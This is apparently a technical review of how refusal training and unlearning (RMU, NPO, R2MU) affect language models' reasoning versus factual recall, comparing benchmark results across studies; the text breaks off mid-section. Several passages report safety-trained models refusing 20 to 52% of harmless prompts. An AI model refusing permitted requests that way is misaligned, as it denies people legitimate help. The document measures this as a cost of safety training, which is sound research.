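# Why safety modifications can damage multi-step reasoning more than factual recall in language models

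## What counts as a safety modification, as recall and as reasoning?

After a large language model's main training, developers usually change it again to make its output less harmful. For example, they train it to decline dangerous requests or try to remove its knowledge of pathogens. Such changes can weaken some of the model's other abilities. Several studies report that scores on multi-step problems fall while scores on tests of knowledge barely move. Other studies find equal damage, the opposite pattern or no damage. These results differ partly because the models differ and partly because researchers differ in what they count as knowledge, reasoning and damage.

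### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list it receives, so the list at any depth is the original plus everything earlier layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Inside each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately.

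Weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations, which include the residual stream, are numbers the model computes for each prompt.

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is therefore the product of p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) over all its tokens. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a subtraction to distinguish two ways of answering. A direct answer gives only "1854", while a chain of thought (CoT) spells out that 1856 minus 2 equals 1854. The network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it writes down an intermediate result, later passes can use that result instead of working it out again. A reasoning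 model is a language model trained to write a long passage of such steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers.

### Five kinds of safety modification

A safety modification is any change developers make to a trained model's weights or activations to reduce harmful output. This excludes separate filters that screen finished answers. Five kinds are relevant here. Refusal training continues a model's training on harmful requests paired with refusals. Unlearning removes or suppresses chosen knowledge, usually with the help of a retain set, a collection of examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations during harmful output differ from the original ones, which interrupts the output. Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small trained additions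 to the weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. The categories overlap because refusal training and unlearning can use an adapter instead of changing the full weights.

### Where recall ends and reasoning begins

Factual recall means producing a fact stored in the weights, usually as one short answer with no working. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through several dependent steps, usually written out first. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other even on a single topic. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, the start of the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations. It completed the list correctly, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) makes a similar contrast systematically, using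 pairs of prompts generated from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents, where one prompt needs direct retrieval and the other needs several inferences.

Most real questions need both recall and reasoning, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, place tasks on a continuum according to how much the model must transform information between question and answer. They also trained a simple classifier to read the correct option from a model's activations before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the classifier beat the best constant guess by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions that rely on recall. The margin was 11 points on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, and in two other models the classifier barely beat guessing on that test. This fits the intuition that a model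 can retrieve a stored answer at once but needs time to work out a new one. But the boundary is blurry, since the margin was 22 points on a biomedical recall test and 18 on a logic test. One classifier's failure also does not prove that the information is missing.

A more practical criterion for reasoning is whether writing out the steps improves accuracy. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets with and without written steps. Accuracy rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but hardly at all on questions of common sense or reading comprehension. MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that chain several facts together, also showed no overall gain, so a question that takes several steps is apparently not enough for written steps to help. They attribute most of the benefit to carrying out symbolic operations and keeping track of the results, which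 is one reason to test reasoning with mathematics.

### The tests

Six benchmarks cover most of the range. The guessing rates below are what a model would score, on average, by answering at random.

| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Guessing rate | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | Short free answer | About 0 | Recall |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | One of four options | 25% | Recall, with some calculation |
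| GPQA | Expert-written biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options | 25% | Both |
| GSM8K | School word problems | A number | About 0 | Short chains of arithmetic |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems | A number or expression | About 0 | Longer derivations |
| AIME | A US high-school mathematics competition | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | Long derivations |

TriviaQA tests recall only in its "closed-book" form, because including the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt turns the task into reading comprehension. GPQA is hard to classify because a model can fail a question by lacking a fact or by misapplying one, so a lower score alone doesn't show which kind of damage occurred. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPQA has 448 questions and that skilled, well-resourced non-experts answer 34% correctly. GSM8K is easier to interpret. Its problems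 typically take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it alongside MMLU to check models after safety interventions.

Even a mathematics score mixes skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, to stop it reciting memorized text. This was not a safety modification, but it shows how differently abilities can respond to one change. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on open-book questions, 74 to 86% on closed-book questions and 66 to 74% on mathematics. On one GSM8K problem, it wrote exactly the same steps as the original model, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but added the numbers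 to get 220 instead of 260. A lower GSM8K score could therefore reflect arithmetic errors in a model whose reasoning is otherwise sound.

### Why MMLU is a poor measure of recall, and a popular one

Many MMLU questions test recall, and a much smaller share require calculation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) cites a logical fallacies question that mostly requires knowing the definition of an argument from ignorance. The high-school mathematics section includes a question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. Sprague and colleagues found that up to 95% of the total gain from written steps on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder successor with up to ten options per question, calls the original "mostly knowledge-driven".

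*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) quantifies the mixture using the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 test questions. About 78% of the questions lie outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and a model's overall rank follows its accuracy on those questions more closely than its accuracy on the STEM ones. Yet the two underlying abilities correlate at 0.965 across models. This correlation justifies using a single total to rank ordinary models, but not to assess modified ones, because abilities that improve together as models get better can still diverge when a developer alters a single model, as they did in OLMo-2.

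MMLU's multiple-choice format can also hide damage. In the original procedure of Hendrycks and colleagues, the model writes no solution, and the evaluator takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability. A model that can no longer write coherent text might still pass, which is why *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures repetitive output separately from MMLU when it checks for damage from unlearning. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also points out that a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer doesn't improve accuracy until that answer overtakes the others. Likewise, a modification can make many correct answers less probable without changing the score, as long as they remain the most probable options.

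Picking an option is also easier than producing a fact. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above" on SciQ and MathQA, the median drop in accuracy was 34.6 points. Adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The models evidently relied on seeing the right answer among the options. MMLU uses the same format, so it may have the same problem.

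Researchers still use multiple-choice benchmarks because they are easy to run and customary. Scoring takes one short computation per question, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that standard software makes these benchmarks easy to apply. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) explains that WMDP, the usual test for unlearning hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, comes with MMLU as its measure of what the model should keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC as the common checks on general ability, none of which involves long worked mathematics.

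A study can therefore report "capabilities preserved" without having tested the abilities most in question. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) draws that conclusion for a safety-trained model that reads images and text, based on a 0.39-point drop on MMLU, a 0.45-point drop on a college-level test with images, and a third test of vision and language. These results are decent evidence that the model kept its knowledge, but little evidence about whether it can still complete a ten-step derivation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) checks more widely, using eight benchmarks that include GSM8K, AIME 2025 and PopQA (a test of factual recall), and reports both the individual scores and their average.

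### Three measures of damage

The simplest measure is points lost, the score before the modification minus the score after. Most research on reasoning models uses this measure. *Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a reasoning model loses in safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, or zero if performance holds or improves.

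Point losses are hard to compare across tests, though, because losing 10 points from a score of 90% is a much smaller proportional loss than losing 10 from 20%. Merullo and colleagues report the share of the score retained, which is the later score divided by the earlier one. This accounts for different starting scores but not for guessing, which still gets about a quarter of MMLU right. If a model scored 60% on both MMLU and GSM8K before a modification destroyed it completely, it would then guess on MMLU and fail every GSM8K problem, retaining 42% of its MMLU score and none of its GSM8K score. Reasoning would appear to have suffered more, even though the model had lost both abilities entirely.

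Correcting for guessing removes this bias. For accuracy *a* and guessing rate *g*, the chance-corrected score is

(a − g) / (1 − g),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The idea comes from the marking of school and university exams. *STEER-ME* (2025) uses an older version, in which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer on a question with *k* options costs 1/(k − 1). With g = 1/k, the average of those marks is exactly the formula above. When only the share retained is of interest, the denominator cancels and the calculation becomes (a₁ − g) / (a₀ − g), where a₀ is accuracy before the modification and a₁ accuracy after it.

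A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A modification lowers a model's score from 50% to 40% on a four-option recall test and from 30% to 21% on a free-answer mathematics test.

| | Before | After | Points lost | Share retained | Share retained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (g = 25%) | 50% | 40% | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Mathematics (g = 0) | 30% | 21% | 9 | 70% | 70% |

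Recall lost slightly more points than mathematics but retained a larger share of its original score. After the correction, recall retains (40 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 60%, a smaller share than mathematics.

Guessing also distorts comparisons in real data. Merullo and colleagues report that accuracy on the mathematics section of MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8% after their edit, so the model kept about 67% of its original score. If guessing among ten options yields 10%, subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 43%. Paquin and Jain tested whether stronger models lose more accuracy as questions require longer chains of inference. Their first analysis found a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to longer chains, which suggested a strong effect. However, simulated answers with a guessing floor and no such effect produced a correlation of −0.90. When Paquin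 and Jain included the floor in their statistical model, a small effect remained.

The correction depends on the guessing rate, which is not always one over the number of options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of always giving the most frequently correct answer, which is higher if some answers are correct more often than others. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction question by question because its questions differ in their number of options. The formula also assumes that a damaged model guesses, but a model that refuses to answer or writes something unreadable can score below the guessing rate and get a negative corrected score. A refusal can't occur when the test compares the probabilities of four letters, but on GSM8K it counts as a wrong answer.

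### The claim under test

The claim is that a safety modification reduces reasoning by a larger share than recall. That means (a₁ − g) / (a₀ − g), the share of above-guessing accuracy that remains, is smaller for a test of multi-step reasoning than for a test of factual recall, when both tests compare the same modified model with the same original. A fall in mathematics scores alone does not support this, since recall may have fallen just as far. A flat MMLU score beside a falling GSM8K score does support it, but MMLU can distort the comparison in two ways. It includes calculation questions, so its score falls when reasoning suffers, which hides part of any real difference. Correct guesses also keep its score up, which can create a false difference if the shares aren't corrected for guessing. The best evidence would compare a free-answer recall test such as TriviaQA with worked mathematics,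 on a model that scored well above guessing on both before modification, with enough questions to tell a loss from noise.

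## What does refusal training cost?

Researchers suspected that safer models were weaker even before reasoning models existed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of an "alignment tax", which suggested that a safety-trained model might perform worse than the raw model behind it. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that safety training often lowers overall performance.

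Reasoning models made the problem more pressing because training a model to reason tends to weaken its existing safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect without any retraining. In Qwen3 models, whose reasoning trace users can switch on or off, switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Developers may therefore add another round of safety training after the reasoning training. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes such a round, which aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

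### A large loss in one reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of that extra round. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had built from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained all its weights for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every reasoning trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, the trace discusses the request at length before the refusal. They then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful prompts. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers that an automatic moderation model judged harmful.

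| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than the chat model had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the test scores much less, but it also reduced harmful answers less, leaving the harmful score at nearly twice the chat model's. Its ten-point drop on AIME is three problems out of 30, too few to mean much on their own.

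A reasoning model can evidently lose a lot of its reasoning ability in this way. But Huang and colleagues did not run a recall benchmark, so their experiment alone cannot show that reasoning suffers more than recall. Their closest substitute is GPQA, which relies more on knowledge than MATH-500 does. After correction for guessing, the DirectRefusal model kept 31% of its GPQA score and 53% of its MATH-500 score, while the SafeChain model kept 79% and 95%. GPQA scores therefore fell more, which is the opposite of the claimed asymmetry. This isn't good evidence against the claim, though, because GPQA tests both recall and reasoning.

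Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score from 55.6% to 40.4% and its harmful score from 50.7 to 6.3. It lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score from 49.5% to 34.8% and its harmful score from 29.5 to 1.2. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, but the harmful score stayed high at 42.1. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by eight points without making the model safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5. At least some of the damage must therefore come from the additional training itself rather than from the model becoming safer.

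### The disagreement over SafeChain

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented their dataset as a way to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning. They tested it on two smaller DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and according to Huang and colleagues, scores on some reasoning tests even improved. But Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks with s1.1-32B, and wrote that this contradicted the earlier claim.

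Wang, Tu and colleagues later retested the two DeepSeek models that Jiang and colleagues had used, and the results mostly support the earlier findings. They trained each model on 1,000 randomly chosen SafeChain examples and, separately, on the full 40,000. The 7B model averaged 60.4% on five tests before training, 60.6% after the small set and 59.7% after the full one. The 1.5B model's average fell from 44.2% to 41.3% after the small set and 40.0% after the full one. Most of the drop after the full set came from AIME, where the model solved four problems instead of nine. Its MATH-500 score fell less, from 78.2% to 76.8%.

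Both sides could be right about their own models. SafeChain's traces come from a larger DeepSeek model, so their style is already close to that of the smaller ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why their DeepSeek model lost so little. Another possible explanation is that SafeChain does little damage partly because it changes little. In *SAVeR²*, a 7B DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain averaged 49.6% on a group of safety tests, against 44.0% without it. Wang, Tu and colleagues measured a bigger improvement on their own tests, from 45.4% to 67.1% with 1,000 examples, but other data produced far higher scores.

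### A comparison that includes MMLU

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) incidentally compares knowledge and reasoning. It develops a defense called DeepRefusal and uses plain refusal training as a baseline on four chat models. The training set combined 2,000 harmful examples with 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to discourage over-refusal. Training lasted one epoch and used a low-rank adapter.

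The shares below are corrected for guessing.

| Model | MMLU | Share retained | GSM8K | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.82% → 63.84% | 100% | 75.44% → 70.51% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.38% → 45.90% | 98% | 22.97% → 20.77% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.00% → 57.50% | 96% | 41.70% → 41.32% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B | 50.20% → 50.73% | 102% | 27.90% → 29.42% | 105% |

Llama-3 fits the claim well. Its MMLU score didn't change, but its GSM8K score fell by 4.9 points, or about 65 of the 1,319 problems. If the two GSM8K scores came from separate samples of questions, they would usually differ by no more than about 3.4 points by chance. Llama-2 looks similar in relative terms, but its GSM8K score fell by only 2.2 points, which could be noise. Mistral's results lean the other way, with a small loss on MMLU and almost none on GSM8K. Gemma improved slightly on both.

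One model in four shows the asymmetry clearly. Mistral is a useful counterexample because refusal training changed its behavior the most. The training cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 36.7% to 0% for Mistral, but only from 2.4% to 0.2% for Llama-3. If learning to refuse were what damaged reasoning, Mistral should have lost more reasoning ability than Llama-3.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant of this training, in which each model learned to refuse after the first few words of a harmful answer had appeared. Llama-3 then scored 72.10% on GSM8K, a loss of 3.3 points instead of 4.9. Mistral scored 39.80%, a loss of 1.9 points instead of 0.4. A modest change to the training can thus shift the GSM8K result by about one and a half points, which is large relative to the losses being measured.

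The clearest decline in this experiment was on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended conversations out of 10. All four models scored lower after refusal training. Mistral dropped from 6.55 to 5.33 and Gemma from 5.40 to 4.47, although Gemma had lost nothing on MMLU or GSM8K. The trained models also refused between 20% and 51% of 200 harmless prompts from two tests of over-refusal.

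### Better examples

The losses reported in Safety Tax were large enough that several groups tried to reduce them, and most began with the training data. Wang, Tu and colleagues collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight categories and wrote a safety policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer based on the relevant policy. GPT-4o graded each result for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and from these the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000, which they named STAR-1.

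In one study, refusal training raised the average safety score of five R1-Distill models, which are smaller models that learned to reason from R1's output, by 40 points and lowered their average over five reasoning tests by 1.1 points. The change in a model's reasoning average ranged from a loss of 3.0 points in a 7B model to a gain of 1.3 in the 32B model. Average scores hardly changed on MATH-500 (down 0.2 points) and MMLU-Pro (up 0.2). The larger drop on AIME amounts to five problems, with the five models together solving 65 instead of 70.

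MMLU-Pro is the closest thing to a recall test in that study, but Wang, Tu and colleagues describe it as a test of complex, knowledge-intensive reasoning, so it measures both recall and reasoning. Both scores stayed flat, so the study doesn't show more damage to reasoning than to recall.

The same examples did much more harm when Xie, Huang and colleagues used STAR-1 on s1.1-7B, whose MATH-500 score fell from 81.4% to 54.3%. In the original study, the R1-Distill model of the same size rose from 86.2% to 87.4%. Two differences may help explain the gap. STAR-1's traces come from R1, which had also supplied the training text for the R1-Distill models. Xie, Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate (the scale of each weight update) five times as high. Huang and colleagues had used the same high rate in Safety Tax. Neither experiment varied the learning rate on its own, so some of the best-known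 losses may be partly due to the high rate.

Xie, Huang and colleagues favor the first explanation, arguing that damage occurs when the safety examples are unlike the text the model would write itself. They propose a remedy called distribution-grounded refinement, in which the model rewrites each safety trace and each refusal in its own words before the usual training. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of performing it, and in those cases the original text stays.

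Ordinary training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered s1.1-7B's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples lowered it to 48.7%. Average safety was only slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On s1.1-32B, the reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

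In a further experiment, as Xie, Huang and colleagues added more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to MATH-500 problems drifted away from its earlier answers, and reasoning accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second experiment is stronger evidence that style affects accuracy, because the harmful requests and the decisions to refuse stayed the same while the wording changed. But it doesn't isolate style completely, since rewriting a fixed one-sentence trace can also make it longer and more varied.

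The length of safety traces may itself matter, but the evidence is confusing. Xie, Huang and colleagues summarize *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) as finding that shorter traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. Yet DirectRefusal, which has the shortest traces, did the most damage in Safety Tax, perhaps because it teaches a model to cut its thinking short.

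The 32B experiment also happens to repeat part of Safety Tax, with the same model, refusal data, learning rate and number of epochs. GPQA ended at 35.4% both times, but MATH-500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in Safety Tax and only from 92.6% to 74.4% in the 32B experiment. The difference between a 43-point loss and an 18-point loss is a strong reason not to treat any single figure as the size of the safety tax.

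*ThinkSafe* (2026) extends the idea of familiar wording by having the model generate its own safety examples from the start. It reports a favorable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and R1-Distill models.

### Reinforcement learning

Refusal training can use reinforcement learning instead of imitating written examples. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Huang and colleagues had left open whether their findings would apply to this method.

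*SAVeR²* first trains R1-Distill models briefly on 100 written examples. A grader then scores each response to a harmful request on four points, including whether the reasoning trace assesses the danger and whether the answer agrees with the trace. The same training run also includes mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers.

The method then looks for conflicts between the two kinds of training. Let gₛ be the gradient for safety, the direction in weight space that the safety training calls for, and let gᵣ be the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product gₛ·gᵣ is negative, a step for safety would undo some progress on reasoning. In that case the method replaces gₛ with

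g̃ₛ = gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ.

This subtracts the part of gₛ that points against gᵣ. The remainder is at right angles to gᵣ, so to a first approximation a small safety step doesn't change reasoning performance. Larger steps can still harm reasoning through second-order effects, which grow with the square of the learning rate. The method also protects only what the practice problems use, so it doesn't protect a stored fact that none of them requires.

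The three smaller models' averages on five general tests were almost unchanged, going from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5B, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7B and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14B, while average safety rose by 28 to 52 points. Individual tests moved more. The 7B model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The 14B model lost three points on the knowledge test and less than one on MATH-500, so its recall fell more than its reasoning, the reverse of the asymmetry this report examines. The full R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on the same knowledge test after training. *SAVeR²* labels that test MMLU but cites the MMLU-Pro paper in its main text, so it's unclear which version the researchers ran.

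Without the gradient correction, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 93.1% for the full method and 92.8% before training. Standard reinforcement learning with a single safety score, no practice problems and no correction gave 91.8%. Both versions without the correction therefore lost only about one or two points, far less than models lost after being trained to imitate DirectRefusal.

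Latif and colleagues restored safety with an even smaller intervention. Their method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the original model's weights toward those of the higher-scoring copies. It also continually pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Training on only 30 prompts made VibeThinker-3B safer and largely preserved its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems.

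### Did knowledge hold up?

The table compares results on mathematics and knowledge for 7B models. Each study used its own safety tests and settings, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Training | Model | Average safety | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 86.2% → 87.4% | 49.3% → 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | 38.3% → 98.4% | 81.4% → 54.3% | 28.7% → 11.0% |
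| DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 38.3% → 99.5% | 81.4% → 10.2% | 28.7% → 11.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | s1.1-7B | 38.3% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 65.6% | 28.7% → 20.1% |
| SAVeR² | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0% → 92.8% | 92.8% → 93.1% | 48.6% → 50.4% (MMLU or MMLU-Pro) |

The mathematics and knowledge scores either both held or both collapsed. This is weak evidence of equal damage, because the s1.1-7B rows are hard to trust as a measure of knowledge. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4% on the same MMLU-Pro test, twice the score of s1.1-7B before any safety training. Reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge. Xie, Huang and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace, so a long trace could have reached the limit before the answer.

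After training on R1-ACT, another refusal set, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%, which is below chance. Many responses therefore probably contained no usable answer, because the model either refused or never finished. None of these main comparisons includes a short-answer recall test, which would avoid much of this confusion.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. STAR-1 is a fairly direct counterexample because it uses the same order and the same kind of supervised training. Its 32B model went from 68.4% to 96.1% on safety, while its reasoning average rose from 74.8% to 76.1%. The small reasoning gain may be noise, but there is no sign of a large loss.

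Models also seem to need very little training to become much safer. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the full 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. Reasoning accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, so most of the damage may have come from examples that added little safety.

The case for *SAVeR²* is weaker than its scores suggest, because the model was also trained on mathematics and programming problems throughout its safety training. Those problems could have repaired damage rather than prevented it. When the researchers removed them, the model's MATH-500 score fell about two points, to 90.6%. The loss from safety training itself is probably closer to two points than to zero.

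Safety training that does little damage to reasoning can still make a model refuse many harmless prompts. Without special training against over-refusal, the 7B version of SAVeR² refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. Its safety results match those of the model with the strong reasoning scores, so the two appear to be the same model. Adding harmless examples cut the refusal rate to 22.3% but lowered average safety on two tests from 99.0% to 96.0%. Even the ten-example DirectRefusal model answered only 51.8% of the harmless prompts in a similar test, while the original model answered all of them.

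## What does unlearning damage besides its target?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still reach it. Developers use unlearning to remove that knowledge, so that the model can't provide it even if a prompt gets past its refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for unlearning and introduces WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions. But nobody knows exactly which weights hold a given subject, so training that suppresses knowledge of virus engineering may also change how the model answers ordinary biology questions or solves equations.

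### Forgetting and retaining at once

Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two losses, which are numbers that training tries to lower:

ℓ_forget + γ ℓ_retain.

The forget loss is computed on a forget set, such as a collection of papers on pathogens. The retain loss is computed on the retain set and grows as the model's behavior on those examples drifts from the original. The weight γ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

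Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. It runs a hazardous passage x through the model up to a chosen layer and compares the activations there, M(x), with a random vector u multiplied by a constant c. The forget loss is the squared distance

‖M(x) − c·u‖².

As training shrinks this distance, the activations for hazardous text become more like noise, and later layers get little usable information from them. For a passage from the retain set, the loss is ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², where M₀ is the original model, so the activations should stay close to their original values.

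Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the output instead. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a gentler form of gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which just makes the forget set's text less and less probable. NPO treats that text as an answer people have rejected. It divides the probability the current model gives the text by the probability the original model gave it, and calls the ratio r. The forget loss is

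(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1, and a training step is the same as in gradient ascent. As r falls, the size of the push shrinks in proportion to r^β / (1 + r^β), so training eases off once the text has become improbable. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

Neither loss mentions reasoning. The retain loss can protect a ten-step derivation only if something in the retain set resembles one.

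### Two models, opposite results

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two R1-Distill models, one with 8 billion weights built on Llama and one with 14 billion built on Qwen. They used biology articles as the forget set and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. The unlearning worked about equally well on both models. Accuracy on WMDP, where guessing would give 25%, fell from 61.8% to 30.7% in the smaller model and from 75.7% to 30.6% in the larger one.

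The side effects were quite different. The shares in this table are corrected for guessing, using a guessing rate of 8.4% for the mean of the three reasoning tests.

| Test | 8B model | Share retained | 14B model | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% → 46.0% | 75% | 73.4% → 68.2% | 89% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% → 26.0% | 78% | 53.3% → 33.3% | 62% |
| MATH-500 | 86.0% → 86.4% | 100% | 93.8% → 72.9% | 78% |
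| GPQA | 38.9% → 36.0% | 79% | 50.0% → 40.5% | 62% |
| Mean of the three reasoning tests | 52.7% → 49.5% | 93% | 65.7% → 48.9% | 71% |

The 14B model's results fit the claim that safety modifications damage reasoning more than recall, but the 8B model's results contradict it. Small samples can't explain this difference, because it appears not only on AIME, which has just 30 problems, but also on the much larger MATH-500 and MMLU. After unlearning, the 14B model solved about 100 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, while the 8B model solved no fewer but dropped seven points on MMLU.

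A second experiment used harmful requests from STAR-1 as the forget set. RMU left the 14B model with 90% of its MMLU score and 67% of its reasoning score, and the 8B model with 90% and 97%. So the direction seems to go with the model and not with the text it was made to forget. (Some caution is in order here. Two of the 14B model's MMLU scores in this experiment, 68.44% and 68.56%, also appear in the first one beside different methods, which is odd for such a long test.)

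It is unclear why the two models differ. They come from different families. Wang, Fan and colleagues also searched over a hundredfold range of learning rates and a tenfold range of γ, so one model may have received a more disruptive update than the other.

NPO did far worse, reducing the 14B model's scores on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA to 0%. There is no MMLU score for comparison, so these results show that NPO severely damaged reasoning, but not that it damaged reasoning more than factual recall.

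### Adding mathematics to the retain set

RMU also did not fully keep hazardous knowledge out of the models' reasoning. On WMDP questions, about 20% of the 8B model's reasoning traces and 31% of the 14B model's still contained relevant knowledge, according to an automatic judge. In one case, the model worked out in its trace that the right option was C, then answered A.

To close the gap, Wang, Fan and colleagues extended RMU to reasoning traces in a method called R2MU. The method cuts each hazardous passage into segments and puts the marker that opens a reasoning trace before each one, which makes the model write out some thoughts about it. Training then pushes the activations for those thoughts towards the random vector too. To protect reasoning, a further term keeps the model's activations close to the original model's on worked solutions from LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with long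 traces.

They also ran the method without the LIMO term, and this comparison is the most informative one in the study.

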